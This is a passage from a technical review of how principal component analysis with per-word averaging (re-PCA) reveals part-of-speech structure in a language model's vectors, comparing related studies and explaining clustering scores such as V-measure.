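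Shibata and colleagues introduced the second PCA, which they call re-PCA, because frequent words strongly influenced the variances in the first. With re-PCA, the standard deviations of the main components of u fell. They conclude that variation within each frequent word had strongly affected the original PCA. That is plausible, since removing the within-word term can only lower a component's variance, and frequent words contribute most to that term. But the change of weights can also alter the variances. In the worked example, it raised the noun–verb variance from 0.8 to 3.2. Shibata and colleagues made both changes at once, so it isn't clear how much each contributed to the fall.

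Their description also leaves out several details that someone repeating the work would need:

- whether they averaged the original vectors or the scores from the first PCA
- how many components they kept from the first PCA, and whether they rescaled them
- whether they recorded vectors on the training sentences, the test sentences or both
- whether they left out words below some minimum count.

If the first PCA keeps all the components without rescaling them, it has no effect on the second. If A is the matrix whose columns are the first-round eigenvectors, an occurrence has scores Aᵀ(x − m) and a word has average scores Aᵀ(m_w − m). The columns of A are perpendicular and have length 1, so multiplying by Aᵀ only rotates the vectors (possibly with a reflection) and preserves the distances and angles between words. The second PCA then works on AᵀRA, which has the same eigenvalues as R. Each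 word gets the same scores as it would without the first PCA, apart from the arbitrary signs, so skipping step 2 would give the same plot.

Dropping components after the first PCA does affect the result. In the worked example, the first PCA ranks position first, "the" second and noun–verb third, so keeping only the top two would discard the noun–verb split before the second PCA could find it. Shibata and colleagues show the top 50 components in their plots, but they don't say whether they passed only those 50 to the second PCA. If they did, a difference between words would have to be fairly large over all occurrences to survive. The noun–verb split evidently survived, but other grammatical differences may not have.

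Dividing every first-round score by its component's standard deviation, so that each component has a variance of 1 over all occurrences, would also change the result. The noun–verb variance over word averages would become 3.2 / 0.8 = 4, and the variance for "the" would become 2.56 / 2.56 = 1. The second PCA would then favour directions where words differ a lot relative to the total variation, even if the differences are small in absolute terms. This is close to linear discriminant analysis, which looks for directions that separate known groups. Here the groups would be the words themselves, so the method still wouldn't need part-of-speech labels. But a large first component would no longer mean that a difference was large in the original vectors.

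### Rare words have noisy averages

A word's average is only an estimate of where its vectors lie, and it is a poor one if the word is rare. If occurrences are independent, the variance of the estimate is

within-word variance / number of occurrences

In the worked example, the within-word variance for position is 7.2. The average of 80 randomly chosen occurrences of a word would have a noise variance of 0.09, and the average of five would have 1.44. For a word that occurs once, the noise variance would be 7.2, because the average is the vector from that one occurrence. Occurrences in real text are also not independent. A rare word's three or four appearances may all come from one article about one company, so its average is probably noisier than the formula predicts.

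Equal weights therefore bring back some of the within-word variation. On average, noise adds roughly (1/V) Σ S_w / n_w to R, where n_w is the number of times word w occurs. If half the words in the example's vocabulary occurred once and the other half were very common, about half of the position variance, or 3.6, would return. This is more than the 3.2 for nouns and verbs, so position would again be the first component.

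The vectors of frequent words tend to vary more between contexts, but usually not by enough to make their averages noisier than those of rare words, because the averages include more occurrences. In a middle layer of BERT, a transformer, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira found a within-word variance of 254.2 for "once" and 81.1 for "winked". If "once" occurs only four times as often as "winked", its average is still less noisy.

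Biologists who compare shapes call the same technique "between-group PCA" and have debated its faults. Farnell (2022), in *An Exploration of Pathologies of Multilevel Principal Components Analysis in Statistical Models*, simulated three groups with 300 unrelated measurements and no real differences between the groups. With few cases per group, PCA of the three averages made the groups look clearly separate. Three averages can differ along at most two directions, so chance differences in all 300 measurements ended up in two components. The false separation became small once each group had 300 cases. In another simulation, a group with only 10 cases stayed an outlier however large the other groups became. Weighting the groups by size corrected the variances of the components but didn't remove the false separation.

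Farnell suggests, as a rule of thumb, having at least as many cases per group as measurements. The 2020 network's vectors have 1,000 numbers, so each word would need at least 1,000 occurrences, and only the most common words in the Wall Street Journal text occur that often.

The danger is smaller for re-PCA than this rule implies. There are thousands of word averages instead of three, so chance differences can spread over many components. The claim is also about classes rather than single words. Noise pushes each rare word in its own random direction, so it would create a split between verbs and nouns only if it pushed most of the verbs the same way. Rare words alone therefore can't easily explain a clear verb–noun split in the first component. But noise can blur a real split or move it to a later component, so the absence of some finer distinction would be weak evidence that the network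 hadn't learned it.

### Minimum counts, caps and optimal weights

The simplest remedy is to leave out words below some minimum count. If the 2020 network used the same cut-off for rare words as the 2018 version, every remaining word occurred at least seven times in the corpus, and the noise in each average would be at most about a seventh of the within-word variance. That holds only if the researchers recorded vectors over the whole corpus. If they used only the test sentences, a tenth of the text, many words would have occurred once or not at all.

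A minimum count also changes the mix of word classes in the data. Names and numbers include many rare words, so a high threshold removes more of them than of prepositions, for example. The result then applies only to common words.

*Optimally Weighted PCA for High-Dimensional Heteroscedastic Data* (Hong, Fessler and Balzano, 2018) studies how to weight data in PCA when some points are noisier than others ("heteroscedastic"). In one of its examples, which is close to word averages, chemists averaged light measurements over time windows of different lengths, and the longer windows gave less noise.

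They consider three common choices of weights. Translated to word averages, these are equal weights, dropping the noisiest words, and weighting by the inverse of the noise variance. If all words had the same within-word variance, the last option would amount to weighting by count. Hong and colleagues show that none of the three is optimal in general. To recover a component with variance θ² from data points with noise variance η², the best weight for each point is

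1 / (η²(θ² + η²))

Suppose the component has a variance of 1 and the within-word variance is 10. Then a word with 10 occurrences should get 55 times the weight of a word with one, and a word with 100 occurrences should get 1,000 times the weight, so even weighting by count gives rare words too much weight. In general, the best weights lie between the inverse of the noise variance and the square of that inverse, according to the summary in *HePPCAT* (2021), a later paper on PCA with uneven noise.

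The theory's apparently strong case against re-PCA's equal weights assumes that noisy and clean points come from the same underlying distribution, so that how noisy a point is has no relation to where it should lie. This assumption is false for words, because those with the cleanest averages ("the", "of", "to" and a few hundred others) are grammatically unlike most of the vocabulary. Weighting by count would mostly find the directions in which these words differ from one another and from the rest, as happened in the third row of the example.

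Capping the weights would be a reasonable compromise. With a cap of 50, a word that occurs 20 times gets a weight of 20, and a word that occurs 50 or more times gets a weight of 50. In the vocabulary where half the words occur once, the cap would reduce the position variance that returns from about 3.6 to less than 0.3, and "the" would still count no more than any other common word.

A researcher could also take at most 50 occurrences of each word and apply PCA to them directly. This gives words the same relative weights as the cap, but it can't replace averaging because it keeps all the within-word variation. It would be a useful comparison because it changes only the weights.

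### The case for weighting by count

Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024) argue in *Zipfian Whitening* that equal weights are a mistake, because the usual mean of a set of word vectors treats every word as equally common. In large English corpora, "the" makes up about 5.9% of the text and is more than a million times as frequent as "isotropy". When they drew 50 words at random from a vocabulary, they got words like "scintillation", "rubato" and "hexahedron", while drawing from running text gave them words like "the", "for", "station" and "were". An unweighted PCA describes the first kind of sample, which looks little like the language people read and write.

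They tested this with whitening, which subtracts the mean from the vectors and rescales the principal components so that all directions have equal variance. They used the whitened vectors to judge how similar two sentences are in meaning and compared the results with human ratings. For GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, whitening scored 52.2 out of 100 with equal weights and 66.9 with frequency weights. For word2vec, another common set, the scores were 56.0 and 66.5.

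They also tried BERT, which produces a separate vector for each occurrence of a word. Whitening the vectors for all occurrences in the usual way gave a score of 64.9. Adjusting the calculation so that each distinct word had equal influence lowered the score to 60.5, below the 63.8 for unwhitened vectors.

These results don't show that re-PCA should weight by count, because whitening uses the components for the opposite purpose. Whitening shrinks the directions with the most variance. With frequency weights, those are the directions along which common words vary, so shrinking them makes rarer and more informative words stand out, which is how Yokoi and colleagues explain the improvement. re-PCA keeps the top directions for inspection, and with frequency weights they would mostly show differences among words like "the" and "of". The results also come from a test of sentence meaning, not grammar.

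Xue, Wei and colleagues (2026) come closer to the question in *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?* because they combine PCA with parts of speech. They trained 300-number vectors on 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia. A program had first tagged each word with its part of speech, so "run" the verb and "run" the noun had separate vectors. They then used PCA to shorten the vectors, with either one set of components for the whole vocabulary or a separate set for each part of speech. In both cases they scaled the vectors to length 1 and weighted each by how often the word occurred, because they mainly cared how well the shortened vectors represent common words.

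To measure what this costs, they took 5,646 verbs and searched 129,677 nouns for one derived from each verb, such as "decision" for "decide". The score is the mean reciprocal rank: 1 if the right noun comes first, 0.5 if it comes second, and so on, averaged over the verbs. The full vectors scored 0.479. These are the scores after shortening, for vectors trained on immediately neighbouring words:

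| Components | Weights | 25 components kept | 100 components kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| one set for all words | equal | 0.253 | 0.428 |
| one set for all words | by count | 0.120 | 0.401 |
| one set per part of speech | equal | 0.207 | 0.395 |
| one set per part of speech | by count | 0.025 | 0.245 |

With 100 components, weighting by count lowers the score by only 0.027 if all words share one set, and using separate sets lowers it by 0.033 if the weights are equal. Doing both lowers it by 0.183, far more than the sum of the two. Xue and colleagues advise dropping the count weights when the relation between verbs and nouns matters.

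The case closest to re-PCA is a single set of components for the whole vocabulary. In that case, weighting by count lowers the score much more when fewer components are kept. With 25 components, it cuts the score by more than half, from 0.253 to 0.120. A plot keeps only the first two components, so the choice of weights may matter more for re-PCA than it does with 100 components.

Count weights did better than equal weights in one test, where nouns had their own 100 components and the correlation with human judgements of noun similarity rose from 0.412 to 0.431. But when all words shared one set of components, count weights lowered the correlation from 0.406 to 0.374, probably because very frequent words of other classes took up some of the leading components. These vectors come from a simple model with one fixed vector per word and tag, so the exact figures may not carry over to an LSTM.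 The results still support re-PCA's choice of equal weights for finding differences across a whole vocabulary.

Averaging gives each word equal weight, but classes with more words still have more influence on the components. In the Wikipedia table, for example, 72.7% of the rows were proper nouns. The variance along a noun–verb direction depends on the two classes' shares of the vocabulary as well as the distance between them, so a small class can be very distinct and still appear only in a late component. Xue and colleagues drew equal numbers of words from each class when they compared how many components different classes need. This sampling requires tags, so a method meant to work without labels can't use it.

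### Frequency as a component

Giving every word equal weight stops frequent words from dominating the calculation, but the vectors may still contain information about frequency. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, applied PCA to several published sets of word vectors and counted each word once, as re-PCA does. In their plots, a word's position on the top two components was clearly related to its frequency, with common words in one region and rare words in another. They give no correlation figure.

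Because all words share these leading components, Mu and Viswanath recommend subtracting the mean and removing the top few, about one for every hundred dimensions. This improved agreement with human judgements of word similarity by about 2% on average. The improvement was sometimes larger when they sorted nouns into concepts such as animals and buildings, for example from 72.0% to 81.7% correct on one test with word2vec. *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) proposes a different way to suppress such directions, on the grounds that frequency arguably has nothing to do with a word's meaning.

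For vectors of 1,000 numbers, this rule would remove about ten components, including the one that separates verbs from nouns in the 2020 network. Removing the top components can make sense when comparing meanings, but someone looking for grammar would lose the main result.

The finding also raises a possible objection to the 2020 result. If the base-form verbs in the plot were on average more common than the nouns, a component that mainly tracked frequency would partly separate the two classes. This difference is likely in a newspaper vocabulary, because verbs are a smaller class with fewer very rare members. I doubt that it explains the whole split, because many nouns are as common as typical verbs, and a frequency component would put them on the verb side. Also, Mu and Viswanath studied fixed word vectors, and u may not carry frequency in the same way.

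A researcher could check this without new training by computing the correlation between each word's score on the first component and the logarithm of its count. Another check would be to divide the vocabulary into bands of similar frequency, such as 10 to 30 occurrences and 30 to 100, and see whether verbs and nouns still separate within each band. Shibata and colleagues report neither check, but Xue and colleagues used frequency bands in this way to compare how many components verbs and nouns need.

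## What the components separate: verbs, nouns, plurals and numbers

### The plots of c and u

When Shibata and colleagues applied re-PCA to u, the first component separated verbs from nouns. Other components separated base-form verbs (VB) from third-person singular ones (VBZ), and singular nouns (NN) from plurals (NNS).

The result for plurals is more informative because their network had no access to spelling. Each word entered it as an arbitrary number, so at the start of training "llama" had no more in common with "llamas" than with "of". If plurals group together in u, the cause must be the words around them, such as "many" before or "are" after, rather than the "-s" that "llamas" and "goats" share.

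The evidence comes from two sets of plots. One set has a panel for each of five tags: VB, VBZ, NN, NNS and CD (numbers). Each panel plots the tag's values for the top 50 components of u. Shibata and colleagues drew the panels for both ordinary PCA and re-PCA. They mirrored the values and applied the exponential function to make large positive and negative values easy to see. This turns 1, 2 and 3 into about 2.7, 7.4 and 20, so the heights exaggerate the larger differences. The researchers report that each tag has its own characteristic components.

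The other set shows both c and u after PCA, re-PCA and t-SNE, with a colour for each part of speech. For PCA and re-PCA, the axes are the first two components. t-SNE places vectors on a plane so that close neighbours in the full space stay close together. It does little to preserve larger distances, so the gap between two groups on a t-SNE plot is a poor guide to how different they are. The t-SNE axes also have no meaning of their own.

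Shibata and colleagues use the re-PCA plot of u to show the split between verbs and nouns. They don't discuss the plots of c in the text, so readers have to compare the panels by eye. Shibata had earlier written that parts of speech appear in u "rather than" c, but wrote in the 2024 grant report that they are most prominent in u.

The milder claim is easier to defend because c contains u, so a difference between verbs and nouns in u carries over to c unless what remains from earlier words cancels it. A plot of c may separate verbs from nouns only weakly because other differences in c are larger.

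A separate graph shows the standard deviation along each component, with one line for all occurrences and another for distinct words. For u, the leading values fall after averaging. The verb–noun split is the largest difference among the word averages, but it might still be a small part of the total variance. Shibata and colleagues don't give its share, and with 1,000 components, the first could account for only 2% or 3%.

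### Reading a component plot

*Examining Structure of Word Embeddings with PCA* (Musil, 2019) gives an example of a component's arbitrary sign. Musil trained the same translation network three times from different random weights and measured how each component correlated with parts of speech. The pattern was the same each time, except that the first component had the opposite sign in the third run. Verbs and nouns were on opposite sides in all three runs.

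A component can also mix several contrasts. Suppose ten words have two numbers each. One number is 1 for verbs and −1 for nouns. The other is 1 for the forms without "-s" (VB and NN) and −1 for the forms with it (VBZ and NNS). PCA gives these scores:

| Class | Number of words | Verb or noun | Form | Score on component 1 | Score on component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VB | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
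| VBZ | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| NN | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| NNS | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

Both numbers have a variance of 1, and the unequal class sizes give them a covariance of 0.2. The components therefore run diagonally, with variances of 1.2 and 0.8. Component 1 has base-form verbs at one end, plural nouns at the other, and the remaining two classes together in the middle. Neither component alone separates verbs from nouns, but a plot of both puts the four classes at four different points.

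If the verb–noun number were 2 and −2 instead, the first component would lie within 8 degrees of the verb–noun direction and separate the two classes. The first component of the 2020 network split verbs from nouns, which suggests that the difference between the classes was clearly larger than the differences within each class.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, found a component that combined two distinctions in a small artificial dataset of sentences with the pattern "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". They made a table of which words could follow which contexts and split it into components with singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA. The first component separated plants from animals. The second component contrasted mammal traits such as "stays warm-blooded" with "lives in water" for animal attributes, and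 growing roots with reproducing by pollen for plant attributes.

They conclude that not every component has a meaning that people can name, and they look for categories in combinations of the components' signs. In their example, mammals share a particular pair of signs on the first two components. Someone who inspects one component at a time could therefore miss such a category.

A part of speech can also have a shifted distribution without forming a separate cluster. Suppose there are equal numbers of verbs and nouns, and the scores of each form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If their averages are 2 apart, a boundary halfway between them puts 84% of the words on the correct side. A plot coloured by part of speech shows two recognisable groups, but the histogram of all the scores together has a single peak, so an algorithm that looks for gaps would not find two groups.

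The colours in the plots come from the tags, so the plots can show only that verbs and nouns occupy different regions. Shibata and colleagues write that parts of speech "are clustered in u in an unsupervised fashion", but finding out whether there is a gap between the regions would require running a clustering algorithm without the tags.

Chance is unlikely to explain the results on VB and VBZ or on NN and NNS, even though somebody had to use the tags to find the right components among the 50. Five tags make ten pairs, so across 50 components there are 500 chances for a pair to differ by luck. If each class has 300 words with independent scores, the largest of these 500 chance differences would be about a quarter of a standard deviation, and a clear separation needs a gap several times as large.

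### What the 2020 plots leave open

Shibata and colleagues report no clustering score or other measure of how well the groups match the tags. They also don't say which components separate singulars from plurals or the two verb forms. A separation on the second component would be a much stronger result than one on the fortieth, which usually accounts for very little of the variance.

The tag panels cover five of the Penn Treebank's 36 tags and leave out adjectives, adverbs, names and past-tense verbs. The same calculation could have included these, since newspapers contain plenty of each. If past-tense verbs lie near VB and VBZ, the first component may be a general contrast between verbs and nouns; otherwise it may be something narrower.

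It is also unclear how each word average got its tag. "Eat" can be VB or VBP, but re-PCA gives it only one point. The VB points probably include many words whose averages mix the two uses. The difference between VB and VBZ would then reflect what those words have in common across both uses.

The paper's conclusion describes the first component as encoding the difference between "NP and VP" (noun phrases and verb phrases), but the plots show only single words. A noun phrase such as "the old llama" also contains a determiner and an adjective, and the plots don't show these words on the noun side. The paper's evidence about phrases comes from other experiments, which predict nesting depth from c.

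These results all come from one network trained on one newspaper in one language. Studies that looked for parts of speech in other networks give some idea of which findings are general.

### Czech embeddings from four training tasks

Musil also applied PCA with one vector per word, but to word embeddings from four networks that handle Czech text. One LSTM network translated from Czech to English and had Czech embeddings in its encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. Another translated from English to Czech and had Czech embeddings in its decoder, the part that writes the translation. Musil trained the third network, word2vec, which predicts the words near a given word, on the Czech side of the same collection of fiction. The fourth judged whether film reviews were positive or negative.

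Musil trained a small classifier on nine tenths of the vocabulary to predict a word's part of speech from its embedding, and tested it on the rest. Musil also computed the correlation between each principal component and each part of speech, coding a word as 1 if it belonged to that part of speech and 0 if it didn't.

| Source of the embeddings | Classifier accuracy | Parts of speech among the components |
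|---|---|---|
| LSTM encoder (reads Czech) | 94.7% | 1: verbs against nouns; 3: adjectives against nouns and verbs |
| LSTM decoder (writes Czech) | 97.8% | 1: adjectives against nouns; 2: verbs against both; 7: adverbs |
| word2vec | 95.0% | 3 to 5: nouns against verbs |
| review classifier | training failed | no correlation above 0.07 |

The classifier did almost equally well on the encoder and word2vec embeddings. However, PCA separates verbs from nouns in the first component of the encoder embeddings, and only begins to do so in the third component of word2vec. Both sets of embeddings contained the information, but it accounted for more of the variation in the encoder embeddings.

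Musil suggests that the decoder organises its vocabulary strongly by part of speech because it has to produce grammatical sentences. In the review classifier, the first component instead ran from negative words like "stupidity" to positive ones like "magnificent". The second seemed to reflect intensity, with words like "average" at the mild end.

Several networks that never saw a part-of-speech label separated verbs from nouns, so the 2020 finding doesn't depend on English or on the Wall Street Journal. But training on word statistics doesn't automatically put this split in the leading components. Word2vec also learned from raw text, and its first two components didn't separate verbs from nouns, possibly because the leading components of word2vec vectors tend to track word frequency, as Mu and Viswanath found. Musil did not check this explanation.

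The order of the contrasts also varied. Adjectives and nouns were furthest apart in the decoder, while verbs and nouns were furthest apart in the encoder. Class sizes can't explain this because both analyses used the same Czech vocabulary. Like the decoder, the 2020 network has to produce the next word, but its tag panels leave out adjectives, so they don't show where adjectives lie.

In Musil's word2vec plots, Czech infinitives such as "říct" ("to say") formed a cluster apart from other verbs, and modal verbs such as "musel" ("had to") formed another. This resembles the separation of VB from VBZ in English. The translation networks had a separate cluster of nouns made up almost entirely of names, such as "Bush" and "Hermiona". Names are common in a business newspaper, so they may also account for some of the variation among nouns in the 2020 network.

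### Clusters in a character-level LSTM

The studies above used tags to interpret components. Hiebert, Peterson and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Word-Level Hidden State Behaviour of Character-Level LSTM Language Models*, first let an algorithm form groups, then checked them against tags. Their network had three LSTM layers of 512 units each and learned to predict the next character of *War and Peace*, which has about 3.2 million characters.

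They ran the trained network over the first 250,000 characters and recorded the top layer's output vector h and, separately, its output gate at every space and line break. At a space, the network has just finished reading a word and must predict the first letter of the next one.

They then used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions of points. It chooses the number of clusters itself and can leave isolated points out. It found 70 clusters in h and 77 in the output gate. An automatic tagger labelled the word before each space, so they could compare the clusters with parts of speech. These are some of the clusters they chose as interesting examples:

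| Words in the cluster | Most common tag | Share of the cluster with this tag | Share of the tag's occurrences in the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| asked, replied, cried | past-tense verb | 100% | 4.5% |
| will, could, don't, just | modal verb | 59.2% | 89.9% |
| unnatural, beautiful, mournful | adjective | 84.4% | 4.1% |
| conversation, nation, opinion | singular noun | 95.7% | 3.8% |

(The last cluster comes from the output gate and the others from h. For the modal verbs, the tagger apparently mistook words like "don't" for nouns, and the corrected share is about 80%.)

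Most of these clusters are nearly pure but contain only a small part of their class. The past-tense verbs in the first row all introduce speech and follow the end of a quotation. The nouns in the last row nearly all end in "-ion". Of the clusters in both sets, 71% either contain only one or two different words or depend on the punctuation just before the space. Modal verbs are an exception, since one cluster contains almost all of them, but English has only a few.

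This network could use spelling, so its clusters are harder to interpret than the groups in the 2020 network. If nouns ending in "-ion" lie close together, their shared ending may be the reason. But spelling alone doesn't explain some clusters. One contained spaces after the possessive "'s", as in "the prince's", but not after the "'s" in "it's", even though the letters are the same.

Hiebert and colleagues also averaged h over all the spaces that followed each word to get vectors for 15,750 words. This is close to the averaging step of re-PCA. The nearest neighbours of "soldier", which occurs 201 times, included "officer" and "footman". Those of "food", which occurs 41 times, were "foot", "folk", "fool", "fear" and "form". All of these can be nouns, but they are near "food" largely because of their spelling.

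Even words that occurred once usually had neighbours of the right part of speech. "Deck" appears once in the novel, as a verb after "do not", and its nearest neighbours were "delve", "dwell", "descry", "deny" and "decide". The only related form in the text is the noun "decks", so spelling alone would not identify "deck" as a verb. One occurrence can be enough to show a word's class, at least in this network. This is encouraging for re-PCA, where the averages of rare words may be noisy. But the network had gone through this text 170 times during training, and an occurrence in new text would be a harder test.

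### Grouping contexts by the next word

Surendra, Schilling and colleagues (2023), in *Word class representations spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, trained a network to predict the next word from nine consecutive words of a German novel. They then coloured each nine-word input by the part of speech of the tenth word, which the network had not been given.

The novel was Daniel Glattauer's *Gut gegen Nordwind*, which has 40,460 word occurrences and 6,117 distinct words. The network had four LSTM layers that read the nine words in both directions, followed by an output layer. Surendra and colleagues trained it on seven chapters and recorded the activity of each layer on the last two. They used multidimensional scaling, which places points on a plane so that the distances between them match the original distances as closely as possible.

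In the first layer, the colours were mixed at random. In the last layer, the inputs clustered strongly by the class of the next word. A numerical measure of separation improved from the input layer to the output layer. A second network trained on the English novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* gave similar results, according to FAU's *Study* (2025), a press release from the researchers' university.

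These groups consist of contexts that similar words can follow. "She wants to" and "they will never" might lie close together because a base-form verb can follow both, although "to" and "never" belong to different classes. The 2020 vectors instead describe the word that the network has just read. A next-word model needs information about both the current word and what can follow it, but finding one kind in its vectors does not show that the other is there.

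The word vectors are also a problem. Surendra and colleagues represented every word by a ready-made vector of 384 numbers and trained the network to output the vector of the tenth word. Such vectors usually contain much information about parts of speech, as Musil's 95% accuracy with word2vec illustrates. If the vectors of German verbs already lie near one another, a network that predicts them reasonably well must produce outputs that cluster by part of speech. The strong clustering was in the output layer, where this explanation applies most directly. It shows that the network could predict the next word's class, but it is weak evidence that the network created the classes.

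A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Word Class Representations Spontaneously Emerge from Successor Representations Trained on Natural Language* (Immertreu, Schilling and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem. It starts with random word vectors and trains them on 103 million words of Wikipedia. The network, which is not an LSTM, reads a single word and predicts which words will follow it, with less weight on more distant ones. In the setting with the shortest range, the next word has 80% of the weight and the one after it has 16%.

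A clustering algorithm was set to divide the 200 most frequent nouns, verbs and adjectives into three groups. One group was 89% adjectives, another 91% verbs and the third 85% nouns. The groups matched the parts of speech less closely when the network had to predict further ahead. Nearby words seem to carry most of the information about grammar, while longer stretches of text mix grammar with topic.

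Two choices may have made the result look better. The researchers used tags to pick equal numbers of words from each class, which avoids the unequal class sizes that complicate re-PCA. They also replaced every word outside the 20,000 most frequent with a marker for its part of speech, such as one for unknown nouns. These markers definitely leaked label information, which may also have happened with the 2020 network.

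In their plot of 13 parts of speech, most classes overlapped in the middle, but numbers formed separate strands at the edge. When set to produce 13 groups, the algorithm put plain numbers such as "56" with "km", "ft" and "million". It put years with the names of months and words like "since" and "until", and it put "two", "three" and "five" with "several" and "many".

If the 2020 network behaves similarly, the single tag CD covers several groups that appear in different contexts. The characteristic components for CD could then reflect dates or amounts of money, which are common in a financial newspaper, more than numbers in general.

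### Why one method finds two sides and another finds many clusters

All these studies found verbs and nouns in different places, apart from Musil's review classifier. They disagree about how large the difference is and what the groups look like:

| Study | What each point represents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shibata and colleagues | average change to the memory at a word | verbs against nouns in the first component |
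| Musil | fixed embedding of a word | from the first component to none, depending on the task |
| Hiebert and colleagues | network's state after one occurrence | many small clusters, often of one or two words |
| Surendra and colleagues | network's response to nine words | clusters by the class of the next word |
| Immertreu and colleagues | predicted words after a given word | three groups that mostly match nouns, verbs and adjectives |

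The broad split in the 2020 network is compatible with the dozens of narrow clusters in the character-level one. A vocabulary could consist of many small clusters, with "asked" and "replied" in one and "looked" and "glanced" in another, while all the verb clusters lie on one side of the space and all the noun clusters on the other. PCA would find the broad direction, and HDBSCAN would find the small clusters. Elman's tree had this shape too, with a main split between verbs and nouns and a separate branch for each word.

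The networks differ in so many ways that this remains a guess. Applying PCA to the 15,750 averages from *War and Peace* would show whether the small clusters line up by part of speech. Running HDBSCAN on the averages of u would show whether the 2020 network also has small clusters.

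## Scoring unlabelled groups against a tagged corpus

People can disagree about how well a coloured plot separates verbs from nouns, because overlapping points hide how many words lie on the wrong side. Nor can anyone tell by eye whether one plot is 5% better than another. To measure the separation, a researcher has to group the words without looking at their tags, then calculate how well the groups match the tags. This task is called POS induction. Researchers have worked on it since the early 1990s and have a standard test and several standard scores for it.

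### From components to groups

The simplest grouping splits the vectors in two at the mean of the first component. In the 2020 network, one side should contain mostly verbs and the other mostly nouns. To find finer classes, a researcher must choose how many components to keep, which clustering algorithm to use and how many clusters to look for.

Keeping too few components can discard a real distinction, as in the earlier worked example. Keeping too many adds noise, because clustering algorithms compare distances, and every component adds to the distance even if it is unrelated to grammar. Gupta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Clustering of Text Representations for Supervision-free Probing of Syntax*, had this problem with vectors from mBERT, a version of the transformer BERT trained on many languages. Clustering the full vectors was 72.4% accurate, and compressing them first raised accuracy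 to 75.3%. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Pre-trained Language Models and Hand-crafted Features for Unsupervised POS Tagging*, compress vectors of 1,024 numbers to five before choosing among 45 classes. Both groups trained a network to do the compression, so PCA might need more than five components.

The usual algorithm is k-means. It starts with k centres, assigns each word to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its words, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The result depends on where the centres start, so it takes several runs to get a reliable score. In Gupta and colleagues' ten runs, the standard deviation of the score was 2.9 points. *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*, a 2026 paper on grouping the different meanings of a word, avoids a related algorithm, X-means, partly because its result also depends on the starting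 centres.

k-means always returns k groups, even if the data form a single round cloud. Density-based algorithms such as DBSCAN, a simpler relative of HDBSCAN, don't need to know the number of groups, but somebody has to set how close together points must be to count as a dense region. On the overlapping bell curves from the previous section, k-means with k = 2 would cut near the middle, while DBSCAN would probably return one group.

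Most researchers set the number of clusters to the number of tags, which is 45 in the standard Wall Street Journal test (punctuation included). This uses a little information from the annotators, but not which words have which tags. Trying many settings and keeping the one with the best score would use much more. Zhou and colleagues warn that most systems train and test on the same text, and that some researchers probably chose their settings by looking at the test score. They recommend choosing settings on one part of the corpus and testing on another. When they reran an earlier system this way, its accuracy fell from the published 80.8% to 76.1%, while their own system's fell only from 83.2% to 82.9%.

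### Many-to-one accuracy, one-to-one accuracy and V-measure

Suppose an algorithm has divided 100 words, 50 nouns and 50 verbs, into two clusters:

| | Nouns | Verbs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster A | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Cluster B | 10 | 45 | 55 |

Many-to-one accuracy is the percentage of words whose tag matches the most common tag in their cluster. Several clusters may have the same most common tag. Here the most common tag is "noun" in A and "verb" in B, so 40 + 45 = 85 of the 100 words match, and the accuracy is 85%.

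One-to-one accuracy assigns each tag to at most one cluster and counts every word in a leftover cluster as wrong. With two clusters and two tags, it is also 85%.

V-measure uses entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. Let T be a word's tag and C its cluster. H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag of a randomly chosen word, and H(T|C) is what remains once the cluster is known. V-measure combines two quantities:

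homogeneity = 1 − H(T|C) / H(T)

completeness = 1 − H(C|T) / H(C)

V = 2 × homogeneity × completeness / (homogeneity + completeness)

Homogeneity is 1 if every cluster contains only one tag. Completeness is 1 if all the words with the same tag are in the same cluster.

In the example, the two tags are equally common, so H(T) is 1 bit. The 40 to 5 split in cluster A leaves 0.50 bits of uncertainty, and the 10 to 45 split in B leaves 0.68. Weighting these by cluster size gives H(T|C) = 0.45 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.68 = 0.60, so homogeneity is 0.40. H(C) is 0.99 and H(C|T) is 0.60, so completeness and V are also 0.40.

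A V-measure of 0.40 means, roughly, that the clusters remove 40% of the uncertainty about the tags, not that 40% of the words are right. The overlapping bell curves put 84% of the words on the correct side, and their plot would look convincing, but their V-measure would be only 0.37.

The three scores react differently when the number of clusters changes. These are four ways to group the same 100 words:

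| Grouping | Many-to-one | One-to-one | V-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| all words in one cluster | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| clusters A and B | 85% | 85% | 0.40 |
| four pure clusters of 25: singular nouns, plural nouns, base-form verbs, third-person verbs | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |
| every word in its own cluster | 100% | 2% | 0.26 |

Many-to-one accuracy is perfect in the last row because a one-word cluster always matches the tag assigned to it, even though this grouping contains no information about grammar. One-to-one accuracy has the opposite fault of penalizing clusters that are finer than the tags. The four pure clusters are better than A and B, but they score only 50% because the tags in this example don't distinguish singulars from plurals or between the two verb forms. V-measure ranks the four groupings in a reasonable order.

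Christodoulopoulos, Goldwater and Steedman (2010), in *Two Decades of Unsupervised POS induction*, checked the same extremes on the whole Wall Street Journal corpus with its 45 tags. Putting every occurrence in its own cluster scored 100% on many-to-one, 0.01% on one-to-one and 35.4 on V-measure (on a scale of 0 to 100). Random assignment to 45 clusters scored 14.0%, 2.4% and 0.02 on the same three measures, and a tagger trained on labelled text scored about 98%, 98% and 96.

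They also varied the number of clusters for one system, Brown clustering. With 200 clusters, many-to-one accuracy rose to almost 85%, so a many-to-one score means little unless the number of clusters is given. One-to-one accuracy peaked at 25 to 30 clusters, well below the number of tags. V-measure was the most stable, and they recommend it for comparing systems with different numbers of clusters.

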